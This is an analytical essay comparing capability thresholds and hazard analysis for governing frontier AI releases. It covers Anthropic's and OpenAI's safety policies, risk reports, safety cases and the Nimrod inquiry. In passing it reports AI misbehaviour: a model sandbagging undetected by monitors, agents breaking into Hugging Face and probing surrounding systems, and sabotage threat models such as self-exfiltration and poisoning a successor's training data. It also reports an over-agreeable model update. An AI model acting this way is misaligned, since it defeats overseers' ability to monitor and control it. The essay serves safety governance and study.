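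Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores at all, because the scores show only an order. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The researchers also show that a one-point rise in severity can change the product by very different amounts. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points when likelihood and detection both score 8. Raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 points when likelihood scores 3 and detection scores 8, although that failure is far more severe.

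Ranking can still make a long list manageable. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, mentions a list of 102 risks in which the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the estimated total risk. But the ranking can be wrong if the estimates are wrong. A hazard that would kill 50,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year accounts for five expected deaths a year. If the analysts, with no past cases to correct them, guess one in a million, they will record 0.05 deaths and may rank it below a hazard that injures one patient a year.

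STPA analysts avoid part of this problem because they rank hazards by the losses that could result. Mylius suggests that a team with limited time could choose one loss and pursue only the unsafe control actions that lead to it. This protects against catastrophes only if the team separates them from other losses at the start. The chat assistant's analysts put every death or injury under a single loss, so they would give one car crash the same priority as an epidemic.

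A long analysis may also never be finished. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on hospital units for children and adolescents that proposed 19 analyses in six months. They completed eight and dropped seven because the participants had no time. An AI company that releases a model every few weeks could easily finish a smaller share.

Capability-first teams largely avoid overlooking grave hazards this way because they choose a few catastrophes to consider before they test anything, but this helps only with the catastrophes they chose.

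## When the evidence does not settle the classification

A team that has chosen the right catastrophes may still be unable to tell whether a model could cause one of them. Its company then needs a rule for the burden of proof. It can add safeguards only after someone proves that the model has crossed the threshold, or add them unless someone proves that it has not.

A company that requires proof of safety can act much earlier than one that waits for proof of danger. In the earlier example, experts worried about a model that could answer 80% of a set of laboratory questions. Suppose the test score could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. The company that requires proof of safety will act when a model scores 65%, and the one that waits for proof of danger will act at 95%. If each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, the first company acts three models earlier. In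 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they had proof that their models needed them.

### Anthropic in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it was applying its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The relevant threshold concerned help with weapons for people with only basic technical training.

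Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous top model on some of the substitute tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. These results did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with its help, but Anthropic could no longer rule that out.

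The decision was less of a burden for Anthropic than it might have been, because the company had already decided to put the safeguards on its next top model, whether or not they proved necessary, to get practice in running them. The classifiers at first blocked only material related to biological weapons. The security measures included a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. If a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

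A provisional decision like this can leave a company's other duties unclear. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to define its fourth safety level before it built a model at the third level. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether releasing Opus 4 would technically have broken that promise, since Anthropic never determined that the model had reached the third level.

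More research did not settle the question. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in February 2026 that after nine months and considerable effort, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

A trial from the same period shows why such evidence is hard to get. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt the main tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. Four people in the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did better in 16 of 17 comparisons, but the overall trend was not statistically significant.

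The trial was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. If ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, that would have been twice as many as in the other group, but the difference would still not have been statistically significant. Anyone setting a threshold would want to know whether a model doubled the number of novices who could make a virus.

The results also came too late for the models in the trial, since by February 2026 Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It recommends running trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests are reliable, and advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

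### OpenAI in August 2026

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about Astra but resolved it in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. On 18 August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, along with OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Doubt about Astra was one reason for these delays,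 but OpenAI was also repairing the weaknesses that had let its agents break into Hugging Face.

A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons, because evaluators can let it attack real software on isolated computers and see whether the attack works. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built a web page that could take over the computer of anyone who opened it in a well-protected browser.

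On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing its doubts. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* had described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI's framework allows a release at that level if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, but news readers could reasonably have expected a Critical rating to keep Astra off the market.

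OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have it review code for security but not build attacks. A small group of testers could use it for more advanced work, and OpenAI planned to give trusted defenders the same access. In November, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and repairing software flaws.

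Once OpenAI had settled Astra's level, the main uncertainty was whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation of the test that had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but clean runs cannot prove that a model will never fail. If OpenAI had run 300 simulations, for example, a clean record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 100. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

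OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This did not affect its cyber rating, since Astra had already shown the cyber capability, but it makes it harder to prove that a future model lacks a capability.

OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate, so the public never knew of a Critical rating while OpenAI still considered the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI may have got the safeguards ready in August, since it had been preparing for a Critical rating from the start, or it may have held off finalising the rating until they were ready. Outsiders can't tell which from what the company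 has published.

### Why a promise to pause can distort the assessment

Both companies could afford to be cautious because they could build the required safeguards in time. Karnofsky's argument concerns what happens when a company can't:

1. Anthropic's old policy tied each threshold to safeguards, and implied that the company would pause by itself if it could not provide them.
2. The next thresholds would probably require protection against thieves backed by a state. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without slowing down drastically.
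3. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore do the company great damage. The public would gain little, in his view, because competitors would carry on.
4. Tests do not settle whether a model has crossed, so people have to judge. They come under pressure to find that the model lacks the ability, or that the safeguards are on track.
5. There is a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. A company that paused in this gap would seem to be crying wolf.
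6. The company would therefore do better to drop the implied promise, report its risks candidly and set itself goals that are ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky wrote that he had felt this pressure but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. One decision from that month fits his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. In May 2025, a similar doubt about weapons had been enough for Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards. The different responses may reflect the evidence rather than the pressure, but an assessor who wanted to avoid finding that the model had crossed the threshold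 could have done so.

The argument is weaker where it depends on predictions about other companies. Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI did slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, called this possibly the first such case at a leading lab. But the delay lasted only weeks and came just after an embarrassing break-in, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a pause of a year or more.

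Anthropic adopted most of Karnofsky's reasoning in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the language that had implied a pause with regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It also dropped the threshold that Opus 4.6 had come close to, leaving only the higher one for a dramatic acceleration of research. In April, it made explicit in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

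GovAI notes that a footnote to the old promise let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The original exception covered only extreme emergencies, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic broadened it in version 2.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. If Karnofsky's argument is right, we would expect this candour, because the announcement no longer implied a pause. Without that implication, the announcement also did less to protect people.

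### What the critics object to

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old promise. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that people had relied on that promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder to reach, both between companies and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the AI companies, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, agreed that many staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they now appear. Thomas called this poor judgement and accepted a share of the blame.

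This criticism is compatible with Karnofsky's argument. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for making the promise.

Mowshowitz's other objection, from a second post, bears more directly on doubtful cases. Under version 3.0, he wrote, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety and also decides whether that argument is strong. A company can always convince itself if a release matters enough to it. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, worries that without a threshold that could halt development, danger may rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Karnofsky wanted to relieve assessors of pressure to deny bad news, but whoever hears that news and decides whether to release the model is still under pressure to release it.

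In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer raised a more basic problem in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risk from AI. They criticised the companies' frameworks for treating any ability that tests did not find as one the model does not have. They also noted that Anthropic had deleted a commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Karnofsky argues that a pause would cost the company too much, but a company that has planned for one can bear it more easily.

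Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they never thought of a dangerous ability, that their tests missed one, or that their safeguards will fail. If a company puts each of these at 5% and they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. That figure is much less reassuring than a statement that the model is below every threshold, though it is not the chance of a catastrophe. Many of the inputs would be guesses, and the same commercial pressure could push them down, but publishing them would at least give outsiders something specific to dispute.

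GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and publishing a report that the risk is too high while defending the release will not have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also worry that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Their verdict seems fair, though it depends on the reports being as candid as Karnofsky hopes.

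### Accepting risk without a threshold

A hazard-first team can sometimes avoid these disputes, because some of its constraints apply whatever the model's capability level. But no safeguard is perfect, so someone has to accept the remaining risk, and that person may be under the same pressure to launch.

Many engineers use the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which Khlaaf and colleagues recommended for Codex. In British law, an employer has to adopt a safeguard unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer who wants to do without the safeguard therefore bears the burden of proof. Britain's safety regulator also treats some risks as intolerable in almost all circumstances, such as a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker.

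This rule is demanding, but its result can depend on a number nobody knows. Suppose the hospital would spend $100,000 a year to have staff approve every external email its agent sends, and this would prevent a leak that would do $5 million in harm. If the chance of a leak is 10% a year, the expected harm is $500,000 and the hospital should clearly pay. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $5,000, and the hospital can argue that a safeguard costing 20 times the expected harm is grossly disproportionate. With no history of attacks on similar agents, an analyst could defend either probability, and a manager who is already over budget will tend to believe the lower one.

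The worst outcome is that people write down a hazard and then accept it without examining it carefully. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

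The safety case that the aircraft's makers and operators worked on between 2001 and 2005 included the hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. The Ministry of Defence's project team then dealt with the remaining hazards on weak grounds and classed the risk of a fire from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly before supporting it.

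Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. He also described years of budget cuts and reorganisation, during which the ministry came to put financial targets ahead of airworthiness. He suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to confirm that an aircraft was safe.

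In the hospital studies, teams often failed to think of a hazard. The Nimrod team had listed the right hazard, so better brainstorming would not have saved the aircraft. Somebody needed to inspect the duct, question the rating and have enough authority to ground the aircraft.

### Where the pressure acts and who can see it

Capability thresholds concentrate the pressure on a few large decisions. A company's leaders know that a Critical rating will delay a model, so they have a strong reason to contest the evidence, rewrite the threshold or declare the safeguards sufficient. In a hazard analysis, the pressure can affect hundreds of small judgements. An engineer might change "probable" to "occasional", or a manager might close an item because the meeting has run over, and no single change seems worth disputing. In OpenAI's old analysis of Codex, one such change was enough to move a hazard from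 "stop" to a decision for senior managers.

Outsiders can see pressure on thresholds more easily than pressure on evidence, because companies publish their thresholds. Soon after Anthropic released its new policy, critics compared it with the old one line by line. But Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimates, and nobody outside OpenAI can check exactly when the company became convinced that Astra was Critical.

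Hazard analyses are usually confidential. The public learned how the ministry had mishandled the Nimrod's hazards only after 14 people had died and an inquiry had examined the documents. Even an independent adviser with access to the work had failed to stop the mishandling. Capability thresholds have an advantage in doubtful cases because they are published, but that advantage would shrink if companies published their hazard ratings too. If companies don't publish them, a regulator could ask a developer for every hazard whose rating was lowered in the month before a launch, with the name of the person who lowered it and the evidence for the change.

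## Ways of combining the two orders

Most companies and regulators already use parts of both orders. They combine the two in different ways, and a poor combination can miss more hazards than either order would alone.

### Four arrangements

Regulators often require a hazard analysis only for systems in a certain tier. The EU's high-risk tier works this way, and so does OSHA's rule for chemical plants. Analysts then spend their time where the regulator expects danger, but nobody analyses a dangerous system that falls outside the tier.

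A company can also reverse this and use a hazard analysis to set the thresholds. Suppose the hospital's analysts realise that patient records would leak if the email agent learned to write code that gets round the mail filter. They write a test for this ability and run it on every new version, with a limit of one success in 1,000 attempts. Mylius proposes using STPA in this way, and suggests it can also show which evaluations a company needs. If a new version exceeds the limit, the hospital knows that the old analysis is out of date, but the test doesn't cover hazards that the analysts never thought of.

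Two teams can instead work side by side, each with the power to stop a release. At the chat assistant's company, evaluators would test whether the updated model helps novices with pathogens, while analysts studied its memory, its filters and the route complaints take. This works only if both teams have real authority. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, for example, but the company released it anyway.

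Finally, a company can write a single argument that a system is safe enough, using both capability tests and hazard analysis as evidence. This helps when two traits are more dangerous together than either is alone, such as the ability to break into computers and a tendency to work around obstacles. But the company can also use a good result in one part of the argument to play down a bad result in another.

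### An illustration of why the arrangement matters

As an illustration, suppose a group of systems contains 100 serious hazards. Suppose classification would catch 80 of them, a hazard analysis of every system would catch 70, and the two methods miss hazards independently of each other.

If people analyse only the systems that the classification flags, they deal with a hazard only when both steps catch it. The combination catches 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the hazards, fewer than either method alone. If people apply both methods to every system, they miss a hazard only when both methods miss it, so they catch 1 − (0.20 × 0.30) = 94%.

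The lower figure also applies when a hazard analysis sets the thresholds, because analysts must think of the hazard and the test must then detect it. With a single argument, the company catches 94% if the decision-maker lets an unresolved finding from either method defeat the argument, but 56% if the writers may dismiss any finding that the other method does not confirm.

Assuming independence is optimistic. If neither method can find 10 of the 100 hazards, no arrangement can catch more than 90%. Suppose each method still catches as many hazards as before, and their misses are independent among the other 90. Running them side by side then catches about 88%. In a worse case, the analysts find only hazards that the classification has already caught, so the total stays at 80%. This could happen if both teams worked from the same published list of risks. A company therefore gains more from a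 second team that looks for hazards in different places than from one that repeats the first team's work more carefully.

Using both methods side by side takes more time because analysts have to study every system. At Rismani and colleagues' pace of about 33 hours per product, a regulator would need 33,000 hours to study 1,000 systems, but 3,300 if a trigger flagged only 100 of them for study. Letting either method stop a release also causes more false alarms. If each independently objects to 5% of safe releases, this delays almost 10% of them. Requiring both to object delays about one in 400.

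A regulator that oversees thousands of systems may have to start with a trigger. A company with ten major releases a year could analyze each one. Two or three people could do the work even if each analysis took 330 hours, ten times as long as the analysis of the text-to-image product.

### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, so a legal trigger comes first. A provider that signs the chapter then goes through four steps:

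1. It identifies risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The provider must also search for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
2. It describes how each risk could lead to harm, and studies the risk with model tests and other evidence.
3. It defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and works out which tier the model has reached.
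4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. If not, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.

The provider therefore looks for hazards, then classifies the model, then makes an overall judgement. The compulsory risks close some of the gaps in companies' own policies. A company that signs cannot leave out cyberattack, as Anthropic's four thresholds do, or manipulation, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

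The open search in the first step is meant to find risks that nobody put on the list. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), describes a search that draws on the company's own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, yet the framework covers only the four risks that were already compulsory. Those four may be the only systemic risks OpenAI's models pose, but a company also has little incentive to find a fifth, because adding one creates more work for it.

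This search could easily miss small harms spread across many places. The 50 deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm have to come from a single incident. If a chat assistant encouraged 60 users in separate conversations to stop taking their medicine, it would be hard to call that one incident. The wording allows OpenAI to count such a case but does not require it to.

OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattack, and the upper two closely match the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI begins with automated tests. A low score can rule out a higher tier, but a high score does not prove the model has reached it, so OpenAI also uses expert testers and outside evaluations. If OpenAI still cannot rule out the higher tier, it may as a precaution treat the model as having reached that tier.

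OpenAI has no such tiers for harmful manipulation. It is at an early stage in assessing this risk, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring may be the better choice for election interference, which people can observe only when someone attempts it, but relying on it leaves the release manager with little evidence about manipulation when deciding whether to ship the model.

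The process also has gaps in its coverage of internal testing and groups of agents. OpenAI published its framework less than two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework lists loss of control as a risk, but it mainly covers public models, and the break-in happened during an internal test. Its tiers describe single models, while hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

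Anthropic's policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, Anthropic has to present the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, describe its safeguards and assess the risk that remains. It then has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. A Risk Report covers all of the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones, unlike a test report on one model.

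Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in the series, appeared in February and concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Evidence about Opus 4.6 | Main safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Anthropic found no consistent dangerous goals. | Internal monitoring, security controls and alignment tests | Very low but not negligible |
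| Automated research | The model was far from able to automate all the work. | Monitoring of research abilities and tests for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model knew a great deal of biology and chemistry. | Filters, vetting of exempt users, bug bounties and protection against theft | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model could not yet help a team that already had good resources. | Monitoring of abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

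The section on sabotage comes closest to a hazard analysis. It describes eight ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model could deliberately do poor safety research, hide a weakness in code, or tamper with the data that trains its successor. It could also copy itself to a computer outside the company, or influence decisions inside a government.

Anthropic then argues that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that its alignment tests found none in Opus 4.6. It also argues that the model was not capable enough to have fooled those tests and had little ability to carry out complex plans without visible reasoning. The test results depend on the claim that the model could not fool the tests, because a model that could do so could pass them despite having dangerous goals. Anthropic therefore combines evidence about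 what the model tends to do with evidence about what it can do, whereas assigning a capability level would require only the latter.

The weighing of benefits is much less developed. Anthropic argues that a successful AI company can make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and can tell governments what is coming. It also mentions that it gives nonprofit organisations discounts of 70 to 75%, and that more than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors in 28 days. It concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". But it does not put the benefits and risks on a common scale, and it admits that it may be speeding up less careful developers, an effect it finds hard to analyse. These gaps matter little while the risks are very low. If the risks rise, Anthropic expects to rely more on its discussion of benefits, and a list of benefits will not be enough to determine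 how much risk they justify.

Anthropic chose the four threats by asking how likely and how damaging each one is, whether AI plays a clear part in it, and whether history makes it plausible. It also gave weight to dangers that come with little warning. It prefers to study a few threats well, and leaves others, such as suicide, child safety and users' delusions, to other teams. This is a reasonable use of experts' time, but the four threats are the same as the four thresholds in its policy, so a hazard missing from one list is missing from the other. In the illustration, the second team would then find only what the first had found.

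According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's second report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A capability level could not have provided either the new estimate or the reason for it, and no model had to cross a threshold for the estimate to change. But the estimate rose after the incidents, so the first report had given no warning of them.

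The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the other disclosure, an eleven-month gap in the filters. Anthropic had introduced them in May 2025, so any eleven-month gap before August 2026 must have included February. The first report had counted the filters among the main safeguards against biological weapons, so its rating relied partly on filters that were not running for the contractors. Anthropic had classified its models correctly and chosen suitable safeguards, and testing the models would not have revealed the problem. The policy requires each report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, which gives outsiders some chance of learning about such gaps.

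A Risk Report does not by itself decide a release. It may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days earlier, and Anthropic can release new models between reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, is one such analysis. But an update like the one that made GPT-4o too agreeable would not trigger an analysis, because it added no dangerous ability, so a harmful change in personality may never be examined.

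Outside reviewers can criticise a report but cannot stop a release. METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This does not mean the conclusion was wrong. A single rating in a table would have given METR much less to examine. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report and thinks it should for the next one.

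If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the policy requires the board and the trust to approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. This addresses part of the "boiling frog" problem, in which companies that compare themselves only with one another could all become more dangerous together.

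### Safety cases

A safety case takes the idea of a single argument furthest. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and keeps dividing until evidence supports each one. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

For the chat assistant, the main claim would be that the company can safely release the updated model to its 20 million users. It might depend on four smaller ones:

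1. The model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a pathogen. The evidence is its score on the capability tests.
2. The safeguards keep the four listed hazards within the company's limits. The evidence includes the simulated conversations and the tests of the software that blocks private details.
3. No other serious hazard is missing from the list. The evidence might be a comparison of lists from two independent teams.
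4. If something goes wrong anyway, the release manager will find out in time to stop the rollout. The evidence is a trial in which staff send a false complaint and measure how long it takes to arrive.

A team that used only thresholds would have provided evidence for the first claim, and a team that used only STPA would have covered the second and fourth. Neither would have had to defend the third, which is the weakest. The main claim needs all four to be true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

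Early safety cases for AI could rely on a model's weakness. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. The method is to describe possible attacks, choose test tasks that stand in for them, and show that the model fails those tasks. This joins the two orders closely, because the list of attacks determines what the capability tests measure. But the argument no longer works once a model succeeds at the tasks. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it had to argue from safeguards and the model's behaviour instead.

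OpenAI would ideally have safety cases before any further frontier reinforcement learning, and calls them an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Its first guidelines, from September 2026, cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned. In November, OpenAI published an account of safeguards at each stage, which also covers how it responds to incidents and discloses them.

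If OpenAI follows through, it will close a gap that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Starting a training run would become a decision that somebody has to defend, much as an STPA analyst treats "start the test" as a command that could be unsafe. The documentation would also have to address past incidents, whatever the model's capability level. But OpenAI's aspirations aren't binding, and the September guidelines concern training. A hospital that buys an agent built on the model would still need its own argument about its mail filter and staff.

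Some critics doubt that safety cases can work for advanced AI. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers normally begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system raises unsolved questions about what an agent is. For example, the message board that OpenAI's agents set up lay outside any boundary around a single agent.

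Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a specific proposal, under which a company would have to halt development whenever outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover's argument has two main parts:

1. A dangerous release is not the only danger. Thieves could steal a model, or the methods for building one, before the company releases anything. A company that waits until a model is nearly too dangerous may also be unable to stop in time.
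2. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, so they would probably approve dangerous models. The company would then carry on as before, but with a stamp of approval.

For now, Westover would rather limit AI development directly, for example by barring companies from doing AI research with models less than six months old. An inspector could check a model's age without judging whether the model was safe.

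The second part of the argument is strong, and the Nimrod's safety case supports it. This is a reason not to rely on safety cases as the only check, but it doesn't make them useless. Westover agrees that companies should assess risks, and METR could identify the weakness in Anthropic's February argument only because Anthropic had written it down. The first part applies less to OpenAI's plan than to the proposal Westover criticises, since OpenAI wants the documentation before training continues, not just before release.

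A company could reduce the danger of a persuasive but weak argument by setting some conditions that no argument can override. The chat assistant's company, for example, might require the model to pass a test of how it responds to dangerous plans before the release manager reads the safety case.

### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

A capability score does not by itself tell a company how much harm to expect. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, try to supply the missing link. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI, and their framework has a company work through four tasks:

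1. Set a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept.
2. Build risk models that describe, step by step, how an ability or tendency of the AI system could lead to harm.
3. Use those models to set thresholds in pairs. One member of each pair is a test result that signals danger, and the other is how well the safeguards must then work.
4. Stop development if the system reaches the first threshold and the safeguards cannot meet the second.

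Campos and colleagues give an example of a tolerance: at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is not an estimate of the real risk. It is far looser than the limit in aviation, where the US regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

A simple risk model shows how the pairs work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to damage infrastructure with an AI model's help, that each makes one independent attempt, and that experts have worked out what the AI model's test score implies about the chance of success.

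| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of damage without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | About 74% |
| 5% | 64% | About 90% |
| 20% | 99% | About 97.5% |

The company can now explain why a higher score calls for stronger safeguards, and how much stronger. If its best safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, its model's score should not exceed the one in the middle row. Campos and colleagues expect companies to face this limit often, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. A company that can't improve its safeguards may have to limit its model's abilities instead.

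The result depends heavily on the guesses. If there are 40 groups instead of 20, the safeguards in the middle row must stop about 95% of attempts, which halves the share they can let through. Experts may know little about how many groups would try, or how much a test score says about a real attack. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. One question might be which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. This would make the threshold less arbitrary, but the experts could still all be wrong in the same direction.

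The framework also includes open-ended red-teaming to look for hazards that nobody has modelled. Testers attack or probe the system to find its weaknesses, without being limited to a list of harms chosen in advance. Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outsiders to do this, with enough time, expertise and access, and they want companies to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. If the testers discover a serious new risk, the company has to add it to the risk models and assess it again.

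One example is a model that can read very long documents. The company may have assumed that a model is dangerous in biology only if it learned dangerous facts during training. A tester who gives the model a stack of scientific papers may find that it can learn enough from them while answering to be dangerous. The company would then have to change its risk model, because removing dangerous facts from the training data would not be enough.

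Open-ended red-teaming could catch many of the harms that thresholds miss, such as flattery, leaks through a connected tool, or agents that copy one another's cheating. To do this, testers would need to work with the memory, tools and other agents that the system will have in real use. A few weeks of conversation would still probably miss a harm that builds up over years or affects one patient in each of thousands of hospitals.

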